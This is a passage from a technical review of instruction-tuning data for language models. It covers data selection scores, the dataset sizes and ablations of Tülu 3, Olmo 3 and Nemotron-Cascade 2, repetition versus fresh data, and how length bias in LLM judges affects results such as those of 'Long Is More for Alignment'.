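Difficulty and influence scores agree somewhat about which examples are poor, but hardly at all about which are best. The top 10% of examples by IFD and the top 10% by unweighted influence shared only 10.1% of their members in one dataset and 14.4% in the other, where two unrelated rankings would share 10%. Over the full datasets, the rank correlations were 0.39 and 0.26, although the paper's abstract calls the relationship negative.

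Even the definition of IFD is not settled. Han and Huang divide perplexities instead of losses, which can reverse the order of two examples. If the instruction lowers the loss from 2.0 to 1.0 in one example and from 3.6 to 2.4 in another, the ratios of losses are 0.50 and 0.67, so the second example looks harder. But the ratios of perplexities are 0.37 and 0.30, which makes the first look harder.

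### What "quality" can mean

Some faults, such as false statements, garbled text and responses to the wrong question, make an example bad for almost any purpose, and graders can detect them fairly well. AlpaGasus and instruction backtranslation both selected examples from pools in which such faults were common. The gains from selection are less reliable in cleaner pools, where most examples are acceptable and graders have to rank them by merit.

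That ranking depends on what the developer wants. In Ivison and colleagues' experiment with 326,000 examples, IFD had the lowest average of all the methods, 35.7. But on AlpacaEval, which tests open-ended chat, it scored 57.4, compared with 54.4 for Tülu 2's human-chosen mixture and 45.6 for RDS+. A team that ran only that test would have concluded that IFD finds excellent data. On SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, IFD scored 17.0, while balanced random selection scored 87.9.

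Even tests meant to measure the same ability can disagree. Diddee and Ippolito compared AlpacaEval with IFEval because developers use both to judge how well a model follows instructions. Across selection methods, the two scores were only weakly correlated for small training sets and almost negatively correlated for the largest. On another benchmark, LLMBar, training on the full dataset beat training on any selected subset.

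Liu and colleagues state the selection problem in a way that accommodates this. Let $S_\pi^{(m)}$ be the set of $m$ examples that a method $\pi$ chooses, and let $Q$ be the performance of a model trained on it. The best method is then

$$\pi^{*}=\arg\max_{\pi}\ Q\left(S_\pi^{(m)}\right)$$

Here quality is a property of the whole set, and it can change with the budget $m$, the base model and the tests that define $Q$. A fifth correct recipe for banana bread may add nothing to a set that already has four. A set that is excellent for training a chatbot may be poor for training a reading comprehension system.

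This definition is hard to use because finding $Q$ requires training a model on every candidate set. Scores are substitutes that take less computation, but each assumes something about what will help. For a developer with a specific target, similarity to sample tasks has the best evidence. A developer without one can sensibly start by removing clear errors and drawing a random sample balanced across sources, then adopt a more elaborate score only if the examples it selects produce a better model than that sample does on several kinds of test.

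## Tülu 3 and Olmo 3: what complete training recipes use

Zhou and colleagues needed only 1,000 examples for LIMA, but teams that build a complete assistant and publish their data now train on hundreds of thousands or millions. The larger sets could be meant to cover more skills or to make the model better at each one. Covering more skills would not explain sets this large on its own, because if 1,000 examples were enough for each skill, a model with twenty skills would need only 20,000.

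### Llama 2 and the cost of writing examples

Meta favoured small datasets in 2023. *Llama 2* (2023), the report on its open models, describes the SFT data under the heading "Quality Is All You Need". The team started with public instruction datasets but found many of them too uniform and too low in quality for training a dialogue assistant. It set aside millions of these examples and used a much smaller number written by paid annotators. *Llama 2* reports that the results improved notably but gives no scores for the comparison. The team stopped at 27,540 examples and trained on them for two epochs.

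The researchers stopped there because, when they compared 180 human-written answers with samples from the fine-tuned model, the model's were often just as good. More handwritten answers would have added little, so they shifted their effort to preference training and collected about 1.4 million human comparisons of responses.

The final model also learned to imitate more than 27,540 responses. In later rounds, the team sampled several answers to each prompt, picked the one a reward model scored highest, and fine-tuned the model on it, much as in SFT.

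### How the Tülu 3 team built its dataset

By 2024, language models could write good answers far more cheaply than people could. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) used such answers to build a set of 939,344 examples, which they published in full. Tülu 3 is a family of assistants that the Allen Institute for AI trained from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models.

The team first looked for skills where Llama 3.1 lagged after training on the older Tülu 2 data. For each skill, it built a dataset and model for that skill alone, to see how high the score could go. It then merged these datasets and kept adding, removing and shrinking parts to bring the general model's scores closer to those of the specialised models. It also removed examples that overlapped with the tests, which lowered the scores slightly.

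Mathematics makes up 36% of the final set, coding 15%, general chat 12%, safety 12%, knowledge tasks 11%, other languages 11% and precise instructions 3%. Many prompts come from public collections, including 100,000 from WildChat. The researchers generated about 285,000 more by giving a model a short description of a person, such as a machine learning researcher, and asking it for a matching problem. They used about 250,000 such personas to keep the prompts varied. Much of the set is distilled from other models. GPT-4o wrote the mathematical solutions and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the code. For prompts that already had responses, the team generally kept those written by people or leading models and had GPT-4o replace weaker ones.

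### Removing one part of the set

Lambert and colleagues removed one part at a time and retrained the 8B model to see what each part contributed. In the table, MATH is a benchmark of competition mathematics, and AlpacaEval 2 corrects for response length.

| Training set | GSM8K | MATH | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Safety | Average of 12 scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full set | 76.2 | 31.5 | 72.8 | 12.4 | 93.1 | 60.1 |
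| Without mathematics data | 64.1 | 23.5 | 70.6 | 12.0 | 93.5 | 58.2 |
| Without persona data | 76.8 | 30.1 | 53.6 | 13.5 | 93.9 | 58.6 |
| Without safety data | 76.9 | 32.6 | 71.0 | 12.4 | 74.7 | 58.0 |
| Without WildChat | 75.8 | 31.8 | 70.1 | 7.5 | 95.2 | 58.9 |

Five runs on the full set with different random seeds had average scores between 59.8 and 60.1, so the drops in the last column are probably not noise. Removing the data for one skill mostly lowered the scores for that skill. The two mathematics scores account for 1.7 of the 1.9 points lost from the average without the mathematics data, and the safety score accounts for 1.5 of the 2.1 points lost without the safety data. The exception is WildChat, whose removal slightly lowered most of the scores.

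These results strongly support the idea that one reason the dataset is large is that it covers many skills. Mathematics supplies 334,000 examples, more than a third of the total, yet removing them changed no other score by more than 2.2 points, so the other skills evidently didn't need them.

The results are less informative about how many examples each skill needs, because three of the four tests remove nearly all the data for a particular skill or from a particular source. The persona test is more useful because it removes only about two thirds of the mathematics examples (220,000 of 334,000). Without them, the GSM8K score rose by 0.6 points and the MATH score fell by 1.4. The GSM8K result doesn't support Lambert and colleagues' claim that the persona data improved every skill it targeted. The persona examples seem to have made little difference to mathematics once the set had 114,000 others.

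Removing the persona data lowered the IFEval score by 19 points. Most of this effect probably comes from just 29,980 examples with precise instructions, such as to write exactly three paragraphs. The researchers based these examples on the 25 types of constraint that IFEval uses, so part of the gain may come from training on the same kinds of instruction as the test.

### Shrinking the whole set

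Lambert and colleagues also trained on smaller samples that kept the mixture's proportions. This tests depth more directly, since every skill remains covered and only the number of examples changes. The average score kept rising as the samples grew to the full set, with large gains on GSM8K, but the TruthfulQA score fell.

The result suggests that more examples of the same skills help, but as in the experiment by Raghavendra and colleagues, the models given larger sets probably also received more training. The persona test is another reason for caution, because removing most of the mathematics data lowered mathematics performance only slightly. The team did not try sets larger than 939,344 examples because it had reserved its other prompts for preference training.

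Changing the base model had a larger effect than any of these changes to the mathematics data. After training on the same full set, Qwen 2.5 7B scored 49.4 on MATH and Llama 3.1 8B scored 31.5. This 18-point gap is more than twice the drop in the Llama model's score when the researchers removed all the mathematics examples.

Fine-tuning on 939,344 examples also did not give Tülu 3 a strong chat style. The 8B model scored only 12.4 on AlpacaEval 2 after SFT, and preference training raised this to 33.5. The SFT set mainly taught skills that LIMA's evaluation barely tested.

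### Olmo 3: two sets of more than two million

The same institute's next recipe, described in *Olmo 3* (2025), is larger and includes two published SFT sets. The Think set has about 2.27 million examples and trains a model to write a reasoning trace before its answer. The Instruct set has about 2.15 million and trains a model to answer directly. Both cover chat, mathematics, science, code, safety and other languages, and the Instruct set adds about 228,000 examples of using tools such as web search.

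The developers train the Instruct model on top of the Think model, so its training includes about 4.4 million SFT examples in total. In a test at 7 billion parameters, starting from the Think model raised the average score from 44.5 to 47.8 and hardly affected answer length.

The team chose the contents by training one model on a base mixture of 100,000 examples and others on the same mixture plus up to 100,000 examples from one further category. Each addition therefore increased both coverage and size. For the Instruct set, the base mixture was already broad, and the eight additions changed the average score by between −2.0 and +1.9 points. The mean change was +0.4, so adding up to 100,000 examples had little general benefit.

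The effects on individual skills were much larger. WildChat raised the AlpacaEval score from 5.8 to 19.2. Mathematics data raised the MATH score from 6.6 to 14.2 but lowered the IFEval score from 61.7 to 54.0. Safety data lowered the average, which didn't include a safety test. So adding data for one skill can harm another, at least at this size.

The base mixture for the Think set came only from a collection of reasoning examples. All five additions to it helped, by 1.7 to 8.1 points on average. Persona examples of precise instructions nearly doubled the IFEval score, from 35.7 to 70.4. New data seems to have helped more here because the starting mixture covered less.

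The developers kept at least part of every dataset they tried, because each one helped on at least one test. Under this lenient rule, the final set includes 113,777 examples from an NVIDIA code dataset, even though eight of nine scores fell when that dataset replaced the code in the Think mixture. The ninth score, on the graduate-level science test GPQA, rose by 2.0 points, but it typically varies by about 1.5 points between runs. Replacing data is a harsher test than adding it, and the dataset may help in combination with others. But the size of a published set partly reflects what its developers saw no reason to leave out, rather than what the model needs.

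More imitation eventually lowered performance. When the team continued SFT on a 7B Think model with responses from Qwen3 32B, its average score fell from 70.3 to 64.5. The team then used the same responses in preference training, paired with worse ones from a much smaller model, and the average rose to 72.9. *Olmo 3* suggests that the Qwen responses were weaker than the examples the model had already seen. But Qwen3 32B averaged 83.2, so the responses may instead have been a poor fit for the model, as Zhang and colleagues' work would suggest.

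### Tens of millions of examples in 2026

*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an NVIDIA model that uses 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. The paper's sample counts for each part of the SFT data add up to about 26.6 million. The table groups the sources of all four sets into broad categories and gives their sizes in thousands of examples.

| Category | Tülu 3 | Olmo 3 Think | Olmo 3 Instruct | Nemotron-Cascade 2 |
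|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat and instruction following | 147 | 449 | 446 | 11,400 |
| Mathematics and science | 334 | 957 | 374 | 7,900 |
| Coding | 142 | 669 | 329 | 5,300 |
| Tool use and agents | – | – | 228 | 1,800 |
| Safety | 111 | 90 | 110 | 4 |
| Other languages | 100 | 99 | 100 | – |
| Other | 105 | 5 | 566 | 200 |
| Total | 939 | 2,268 | 2,152 | 26,600 |

Much of the growth comes from collecting many answers to the same prompt. Yang and colleagues turned about 165,000 competitive programming problems into 4.2 million examples, about 25 per problem, and 98,000 mathematical proof problems into 816,000 examples. Olmo 3's largest mathematics source likewise has up to 16 responses to each question. Extra answers to the same problem don't add new subjects, so these developers must expect them to improve skills the model already has, perhaps by showing it different routes to a solution.

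Yang and colleagues offer little evidence on whether the model needs this many. They do report a test in which an agent has to fix real software bugs. A model trained on a mixture of agent transcripts and simpler tasks, such as locating the faulty code, solved 49.9% of problems at the first attempt, compared with 48.9% for a model trained on the transcripts alone. With four attempts, the figures were 65.2% and 62.8%. The gain is small, and the mixture again increased both variety and quantity.

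Nemotron-Cascade 2 uses only 4,000 safety examples, or 0.015% of the total, compared with 12% in Tülu 3. Its main results cover mathematics, code, knowledge, chat, long inputs, agents and languages but include no safety benchmark, so we can't tell from them whether 4,000 examples are enough.

Other recipes of 2026 vary widely in scale. *Rufus-Air* (2026) reports 9.01 million SFT examples. *K2-Horizon* (2026) puts SFT after reinforcement learning, to close gaps found in testing, and trained its 375-billion-parameter model on 330 billion tokens in this stage. That is several hundred thousand times LIMA's total of about 685,000 response tokens, although the *K2-Horizon* count may include prompts and repeated passes. *NebulaExp-8B* (2026) selected only 150,000 examples, divided among mathematics, code and other subjects according to how much each had helped in earlier tests. The resulting model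 averaged 60.99, almost 6 points above its baseline.

### What closed laboratories disclose

These figures all come from developers who publish their recipes, and some, including the Nemotron-Cascade 2 team, also release their SFT data. The companies behind the leading closed models disclose much less. Lambert and colleagues found that, on 20 November 2024, none of the top 50 models on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard based on users' votes, had publicly available post-training data.

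They add that most successful models come with only limited information about their data, code or methods. In 2022, for example, OpenAI gave the number and types of prompts used for InstructGPT but didn't release the dataset. Outsiders can use such counts to compare dataset sizes, but they can't remove part of the data and retrain, as the Tülu 3 team did. It is therefore unclear whether closed laboratories use or need similar amounts of SFT data.

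### More fresh examples or more epochs?

In most of the experiments above, models given more examples also got more training, so the two effects can't be told apart. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) separates them on narrower problems. The researchers work at Baseten, a company that runs and fine-tunes models for customers, and they used four customers' tasks, labelled security, leasing, support and docs. For each task, a model drafted answers and revised them until they passed an evaluation built with the customer. The training data therefore contains few wrong answers, but the evaluation is not independent of the data.

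They increased the number of examples from 5,000 to 15,000 on two of the tasks, leasing and security, and trained Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters for one epoch using LoRA. Loss on held-out examples fell in all six experiments, by about 20% on leasing and 8% on security, with little difference between model sizes.

Tripling the examples also triples the amount of training, so O'Neill and colleagues ran further comparisons that held the total number of examples processed constant. Using 10,000 fresh examples instead of repeating 5,000 lowered the loss in all 12 comparisons, by an average of 16%. This is better evidence for depth than the Tülu 3 samples, because coverage and the amount of training both stay the same.

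The advantage of fresh data over repetition was measured in loss, which may exaggerate it. In a separate test with 5,000 examples, validation loss reached its minimum by about two epochs and then rose, while the judged quality of the answers held steady or improved through eight epochs. Zhou and colleagues saw the same pattern with LIMA. Kopiczko and colleagues found that repetition beat fresh data when they measured accuracy after training on reasoning traces.

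Across the four tasks in O'Neill and colleagues' study, the choice of dataset explained 56% to 87% of the variance in final loss, while learning rate and batch size explained almost none. They attribute the dataset effect largely to response length, since the tasks differ about twentyfold in response tokens per example. Some kinds of text are also harder to predict than others, so these percentages don't measure how much data quality matters.

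The stronger argument for stopping early is that further epochs can damage other abilities. Qwen3-8B scored 0.78 on IFEval before fine-tuning, 0.73 after two epochs of full fine-tuning on the support task, and 0.34 after eight. IFEval scores fell with further epochs in about half of the combinations of model, method and task, and LoRA did not prevent this. Repeating the data may not be the only cause, because one eight-epoch run with a constant learning rate scored 0.15, compared with 0.39 when the rate decayed as usual.

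Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 both use two epochs, and Nemotron-Cascade 2 did best after about 1.5. LIMA used many more epochs, but each one gave very few updates because the dataset had only 1,000 examples, so the recipes conflict less than their epoch counts suggest.

Narrow training also made the models worse at the other customers' tasks. Averaged over five combinations of model and training method, every score on a task the model had not trained on fell, by 0.05 to 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1. A general assistant's dataset may therefore need examples of skills the model already has, so that it doesn't lose them.

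## Long Is More for Alignment: training on the 1,000 longest responses

In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao and colleagues used a very simple rule to select training data. They kept the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest responses, measured in tokens, and fine-tuned a model on them. LLM judges preferred this model to models trained on LIMA's data, which humans had curated, and on AlpaGasus's data, which an LLM had graded. Later selection studies, including *Aligning the Query Space* (Dong, Lee and colleagues, 2026), still use the rule as a baseline.

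If choosing training data by token count works better than choosing it by careful judgment, it may be because long responses teach the model something valuable, or because the judges simply reward the long answers that the model learns to write.

### The longest 1,000 against LIMA and full Alpaca

Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the longest 1,000 examples for 15 epochs. They trained three comparison models from the same base model: one on LIMA, one on the 1,000 Alpaca examples that GPT-3.5 graded highest, and one on all 52,000 Alpaca examples. Training on the full set lasted only three epochs but still took about 1,200 parameter updates, compared with about 120 for each of the small sets.

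GPT-4 compared the models' answers to 1,030 prompts from five test sets, judging each pair in both orders. The model trained on the 1,000 longest responses beat the LIMA model in 46.3% of comparisons, lost 28.3% and tied the rest. It beat the other two models by wider margins.

The paper includes some of the models' answers, such as their plans for a five-day tour of Switzerland. The full-Alpaca model's plan returned to the same towns on later days. The LIMA model's plan repeatedly listed the same restaurants and bars, and broke off before the fifth day. The longest-1,000 model wrote a varied and readable plan, but recommended a local cheese that does not exist.

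People also preferred the longest-1,000 model to the full-Alpaca model, giving it a win rate of 71.0% in 425 judgments on 100 prompts. Zhao and colleagues told the judges to ignore length and an engaging tone. But they did not ask people to compare the model with the LIMA model, so the evidence for the more surprising result comes only from LLM judges.

GPT-3.5 gave most of the long examples a grade of 3.5, well below the 4.5 that AlpaGasus required, and few were among the 1,000 with the highest grades. An example with a low grade can still be useful for training. The AlpaGasus prompt told GPT-3.5 to grade accuracy, and a long response has more room for mistakes, but it can still show a model how to develop an answer.

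### Controls for length bias

On the AlpacaEval prompts, the longest-1,000 model wrote answers about three times as long as the full-Alpaca model's. Since LLM judges tend to favour longer answers, Zhao and colleagues checked in several ways whether length explained the wins.

"Long Is More for Alignment" also tested the rival models with the end token blocked until they had generated 150 tokens. The full-Alpaca and highest-graded models then wrote answers about as long as those of the longest-1,000 model, but GPT-4 still clearly preferred the longest-1,000 model. However, a model that has finished its answer and cannot stop has to pad it. The test therefore shows that padding did not make GPT-4 prefer the rivals, which is weaker evidence than showing that length does not matter.

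Changing the prompt is a fairer way to equalise length. Using Mistral-7B models, the researchers asked the full-Alpaca model for a set number of paragraphs, which raised its average to 197 tokens, compared with 184 for the longest-1,000 model. They also lengthened the highest-graded model's answers to 143 tokens and asked the longest-1,000 model to use as few words as possible, which gave 158. The longest-1,000 model won both comparisons. This is the paper's best evidence against length bias, but it leaves out LIMA and covers only one base model, because no such prompt worked with Llama-2-7B.

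In the comparison with LIMA, Zhao and colleagues rely on the two models' answers to the 1,030 prompts being similar in length. On AlpacaEval, however, the longest-1,000 model's answers were a third longer than the LIMA model's, so length could still have affected the comparison there.

PaLM-2, used as a second judge, reached the same verdicts as GPT-4. A quirk of GPT-4 is therefore unlikely to explain the results, but the two judges could share a bias.

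The researchers also doubled the maximum answer length from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens. Their best model's average answer grew by 38%, but its AlpacaEval score hardly changed (7.88% and 7.83%). Only answers that had already reached 2,048 tokens could get longer, and an answer that long to an ordinary request is probably repetitive. The test is therefore weak evidence about whether a judge prefers a 400-token answer to a 100-token one.

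That same model's answers became shorter after an early phase of training while its win rate kept rising, so the score does not simply track length. But this model was trained on rewritten versions of the long responses, and the paper does not show these trends for a model trained on the originals.

Length bias cannot affect scores on knowledge and reasoning tests with fixed answer choices. On four such tests, the base Llama-2-7B averaged 53.1%. Training on the longest 1,000 or the highest-graded 1,000 responses added about one point, while training on LIMA raised the average to 55.9%. Training on long responses did not lower the average, but LIMA scored higher than the longest 1,000, whereas GPT-4 had ranked the longest 1,000 above LIMA.

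Zhao and colleagues consider their checks conclusive evidence that length bias does not explain the results. That seems too strong, because their scores lack the statistical correction for length from *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), which can change the ranking. In *Diversity-driven Data Selection for Language Model Tuning through Sparse Autoencoder*, Yang, Nie and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-2-13B on 5,000 examples from Evol-Instruct, a set of 70,000 examples that ChatGPT developed from Alpaca's instructions. They used either the examples with the longest responses or examples chosen only for variety. The model trained on the longest responses scored higher without the correction (5.86% against 4.91%) but lower with it (7.04% against 9.55%).

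The problem is still common in 2026. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026), a model fine-tuned on curated examples averaged 340 words per answer, compared with 152 for the baseline. The study argues that its standard of quality calls for fuller answers, but acknowledges it cannot rule out a separate preference for verbosity.

### A small lead on AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval 2.0 compares each model with GPT-4 Turbo, a much stronger model, so the win rates are low. The table gives each model's win rate and, in brackets, the average length of its answers in characters.

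| Training data | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Alpaca | 2.74% (586) | 3.90% (556) | 3.42% (450) |
| Highest-graded 1,000 | 2.69% (745) | 4.87% (540) | 4.91% (502) |
| LIMA | 2.74% (1,360) | 5.64% (1,097) | 6.76% (1,197) |
| Longest 1,000 | 3.16% (1,810) | 4.80% (1,104) | 7.13% (937) |
| Longest 1,000, rewritten | 6.00% (1,732) | 8.44% (1,646) | 11.74% (1,170) |
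| Longest 1,000, rewritten, with noise | 7.88% (1,801) | 8.76% (1,582) | 11.94% (1,199) |

With Llama-2-7B, training on the 1,000 longest responses gave a win rate of 3.16%, against 2.74% for LIMA. On 805 prompts, that gap is three or four wins and could easily be chance. With Llama-2-13B, the model trained on LIMA won both on AlpacaEval and in GPT-4's direct comparison. The two 13B models wrote answers of almost the same length, and a model trained on the highest-graded examples matched one trained on the longest while writing answers half as long.

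The Mistral-7B result is more favourable to the method, because the longest-1,000 model scored slightly higher than the LIMA model while giving shorter answers. On MT-Bench, however, LIMA scored higher, at 6.18 against 5.80. Together, these scores suggest that the longest Alpaca responses are about as useful as LIMA's examples, not clearly better, which is still impressive given that they were chosen without regard to their content.

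### What rewriting and noise added

Two later steps contributed more to the best scores in the table than the selection rule did. In one, Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to explain what was wrong with each of the 1,000 responses and then write a better one with the same content. They suggested changing the level of detail or adding bullet points. With Llama-2-7B, training on the rewritten responses raised the win rate from 3.16% to 6.00%.

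They then used NEFTune, which adds random noise to the numerical representations of the input tokens during training. This raised the score to 7.88%, not far below the 8.20% of Tulu-2-DPO-7B, which was trained on 326,000 SFT examples and 64,000 preference pairs. On the other two base models, the noise added only 0.2 to 0.3 points.

Averaged over the three base models, GPT-4 preferred responses from models trained on the rewritten data in 59.9% of comparisons and responses from models trained on LIMA in 20.2%. With Llama-2-7B, training on the rewritten data led to slightly shorter answers than training on the originals, so the higher score did not come from extra length. It may have come partly from style, since GPT-3.5 had been prompted to add the sort of structure that LLM judges tend to rate highly. But the rewritten data also raised the average on the four fixed-choice tests to 56.4%,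 just above LIMA's.

The comparison does not show how much the length rule contributed, because the researchers did not rewrite LIMA or a random 1,000 Alpaca examples in the same way. One result in the paper suggests that the rule mainly reduced the amount of rewriting needed. An earlier project had used a similar method to rewrite all 52,000 Alpaca examples, and Llama-2-7B scored 5.93% after training on the rewritten set. Rewriting only the longest 1,000, about a fiftieth as many, gave almost the same score.

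### Long responses against random ones

Training on long responses also beats training on randomly selected examples when an LLM is the judge. Shen (2024) tested the same idea independently in *Rethinking Data Selection for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, using Llama-2-7B and GPT-4 as the judge. Zhao and colleagues also compared long responses with random selection, using PaLM-2 as the judge. The table shows the win rate minus the loss rate, in percentage points, for the model trained on long responses against a model trained on the same number of random examples.

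| Data pool | Examples selected | Study | Wins minus losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 1,000 | Zhao and colleagues | 62.2 |
| Alpaca | 1,000 | Shen | 46.3 |
| Alpaca | 9,000 | Shen | 35.6 |
| Dolly | 1,000 | Shen | 28.1 |
| Dolly | 3,000 | Shen | 24.7 |
| Evol-Instruct | 1,000 | Zhao and colleagues | 8.5 |
| Evol-Instruct | 4,200 | Shen | 14.0 |
| OpenHermes 2.5 | 1,000 | Zhao and colleagues | 79.0 |

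The benefit was smallest on Evol-Instruct, where an ordinary response is probably already fairly detailed. Models trained on the full Evol-Instruct set wrote longer answers than models trained on full Alpaca. In Shen's experiments, models trained on the longest 1,000 Evol-Instruct examples did worse than models trained on the full set, and Shen had to keep 4,200 examples to beat it.

Head-to-head comparisons also make the differences look large. On OpenHermes, the model trained on the longest responses led the one trained on random responses by 79 points, but their MT-Bench scores were 4.18 and 4.06 on a scale from 1 to 10. A judge choosing between two similar answers may pick the fuller one almost every time, even if it would give them nearly the same score separately.

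Benchmarks with checkable answers give mixed results. Xia and colleagues, who found that most selection methods failed to beat random samples, also tried selecting by token length. They sorted each pool into clusters of similar examples and selected from every cluster, which preserved variety. With Llama-3-8B, the average score was above the mean of five random sets by 3.2 points on OpenHermes and 2.2 points on WildChat, and on both it was higher than the score of any single random set. With Qwen2-7B, the differences from the mean were +0.1 and −0.6 points. They suggest that long texts help weaker base models most, though two models are too few to establish that.

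Yang and colleagues tested Llama-2-13B on IFEval, which measures how well a model follows precise instructions. The model met all of a prompt's requirements 36.2% of the time after training on full Alpaca, but only 19.4% after training on the 1,000 longest responses. The full set provided about ten times as many updates, which may account for some of the gap. But the model reached 26.8% with 1,000 examples chosen by the researchers' own method, which favours variety. A user who asks for a keyword to appear three times may therefore be worse off with the longest-response model, even if its answers look more helpful.

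### Four explanations

The simplest explanation is that 1,000 long responses provide more training signal than 1,000 short ones, because every response token contributes to the loss. Zhao and colleagues kept the number of examples fixed but not the number of response tokens, and the extra tokens could explain much of the lead over random examples.

The number of training tokens cannot explain why the 1,000 longest Alpaca responses did better than LIMA's data with Llama-2-7B. LIMA's responses are more than twice as long, and both sets had the same number of examples and epochs. The full Alpaca set also has more tokens than the 1,000 longest responses, since it includes them and 51,000 other examples, although training made five times as many passes over the small set. Most responses in the full set are short, and the model trained on it learned to give short answers.

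In *A Scaling Law for Token Efficiency in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Lagasse, Kierans and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models of up to 1 billion parameters to detect gender bias in short texts, holding the number of training tokens constant at about 11,550. Average accuracy was 27.8% with 171 longer examples and 29.4% with 455 shorter ones. This hints that extra length has no value of its own, but because the task is classification, the longer examples probably had longer texts to classify, not longer answers.

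A second explanation is that long responses are harder to memorise. A model can fit a one-word answer without learning anything general, but to fit several paragraphs it has to learn how an answer develops. Zhao and colleagues support this by showing that training loss, as a fraction of its starting value, fell more slowly on the longest 1,000 examples than on random or short ones. This fits Shi and colleagues' finding that models soon overfit to small sets of short answers. However, difficulty can only be part of the reason, because random characters would be even harder to memorise and would teach a model nothing useful.

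Building on the superficial alignment hypothesis, Shen instead argues that long responses teach the model to give the detail users want. Shen read 50 comparisons in which GPT-4 had preferred the longest-1,000 model to the full-Alpaca model. In 33, both answers met the request about equally well, and Shen agreed with GPT-4 that the extra detail made the preferred answer more helpful. In four, GPT-4 had preferred a worse answer because it was more detailed.

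The 50 comparisons came from a test set on which the longest-1,000 model had 151 wins, 36 ties and 65 losses. If the sample is typical, extra detail decided about 100 of the wins. A user who gave no credit for that detail would count those wins as ties, leaving the model with fewer wins than losses. The estimate is rough because only one person read the sample, with GPT-4's explanations in view.

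Shen also told GPT-4 not to let length influence its verdicts, and 94% of them stayed the same. This could mean that GPT-4 had little length bias, or that the instruction failed to remove it. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) attributes judges' preference for long answers to the additional information in them. If so, the judges are rewarding information, but they may still favour answers with more of it than a particular user needs.

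The fourth explanation is that long responses contain a wider variety of features. Yang and colleagues tested this with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal representation of a text into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. Across Alpaca, the number of active features correlated with text length at 0.92. Yang and colleagues take this as support for Zhao and colleagues' suggestion that long responses contain more learnable information.

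The correlation is less informative than it looks. Each additional token can activate a new feature, so the count should rise with length in almost any varied text, whether or not the text is good training data. Their selection experiments are more relevant evidence. If long responses worked because of their variety of features, choosing examples directly for that variety should work better than choosing the longest ones. It did with Llama-2-13B, as the IFEval scores above show, but with Llama-2-7B and 1,000 examples the two methods did about equally well.

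Sorting by length also changes the mix of tasks, which is missing from all of these explanations. Shen found that about 70% of the instructions in the 1,000 longest Alpaca examples used the verbs "write", "generate", "create" or "compose". The training set therefore contains many essays and stories and few one-word classifications. Open-ended test prompts are often requests for writing too, so the long examples may help partly because they are more relevant to the test.

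### Equal tokens and the response-to-prompt ratio

In *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026) compared examples under an equal token budget. They scored every example in four ways: by its total length, by how similar its prompt and response were in meaning, by how rare the words in its response were, and by the ratio

$$r = \frac{\text{number of response tokens}}{\text{number of prompt tokens}}$$

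For each score, they sorted the examples and divided them into low, middle and high groups with about the same total number of tokens. They fine-tuned a separate model on each group, for a total of 48 runs across two base models (Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B), two datasets (Natural Instructions and FLAN), four scores and three groups.

The response-to-prompt ratio was the most consistent predictor of usefulness. Models trained on the high-ratio group reached lower perplexity on held-out examples, and did so faster. Total length did not separate useful examples from less useful ones in this way. Similarity in meaning seemed to predict usefulness on Natural Instructions, but on FLAN the group with mid-range similarity did best.

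The overlap between the scores helps explain this exception. On FLAN, 49% of the high-ratio examples were in the middle group for similarity. When Necula and colleagues removed the high-ratio examples and regrouped the rest, the middle group lost its advantage. But removing the examples with the highest similarity hardly changed the results for the ratio. Some of similarity's apparent value therefore seems to have come from the ratio.

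The poor results for total length do not contradict Zhao and colleagues, who sorted by response length alone. In these datasets, a long example usually has a long prompt. On FLAN, 85.5% of the high-ratio examples were in the group with the shortest total length. One high-ratio example asks for a positive restaurant-style review on Yelp, and the response is a full review. A lower-ratio example supplies a long review and asks for its sentiment, and the response is the single word "positive".

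Necula and colleagues equalised the total number of tokens but not the number of response tokens, and the usual loss counts only response tokens. The median FLAN example has 44 prompt tokens and 24.5 response tokens in the high-ratio group, compared with 113.5 and 3 in the other groups. If these medians are typical, responses make up about 36% of the tokens in the high-ratio group and 2.6% in the others, so the high-ratio group has about 14 times as many response tokens for the same total number of tokens. The same calculation for Natural Instructions gives about 10 times as many.

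The study therefore supports the idea that more response tokens provide more signal, and shows that examples with short prompts supply them more efficiently. It does not show that one long response teaches more than several short ones with the same total number of response tokens. Its responses are also far shorter than the 1,000 longest in Alpaca. Even in the high-ratio groups, the median response length is 24.5 tokens on FLAN and 9 on Natural Instructions.

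Most of the evidence is based on perplexity, which rose during LIMA's training even as the responses improved. If the researchers averaged it over tokens, as is usual, long responses in the held-out data would also carry more weight, which would favour models trained on longer responses.

An LLM judge gave weaker support. Claude Sonnet 5 rated answers to 100 held-out prompts from 1 to 10, with instructions not to reward length. The high-ratio group scored near the top in all four combinations of model and dataset, but the confidence intervals overlapped heavily. Each run also used a single random seed and a tenth of the training data, so some of the smaller differences may not replicate. Necula and colleagues advise against using the ratio as a universal filter, because it would undervalue short answers that are correct and useful.

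## Length-Controlled AlpacaEval: separating length from quality

SFT teaches a model how much to write as well as what to write, so comparing two training sets also means comparing answer lengths. Suppose one set has short, accurate answers and the other has long answers with more mistakes. The model trained on the second set will probably write more, and an LLM judge biased towards length may give it the higher win rate. A developer who relied on the judge would keep the worse data. Something similar may have happened in Yang and colleagues' experiment on Evol-Instruct, where the longest responses looked better than a varied selection until a correction for length reversed the order.

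### The same model, told to be brief or detailed

In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues measured the effect of length without retraining any models. They told models either to give as much detail as possible or to be as concise as possible while keeping the necessary information. GPT-4 Turbo then judged these answers against its own ordinary answers. The table gives the win rates before and after the researchers' correction for length.

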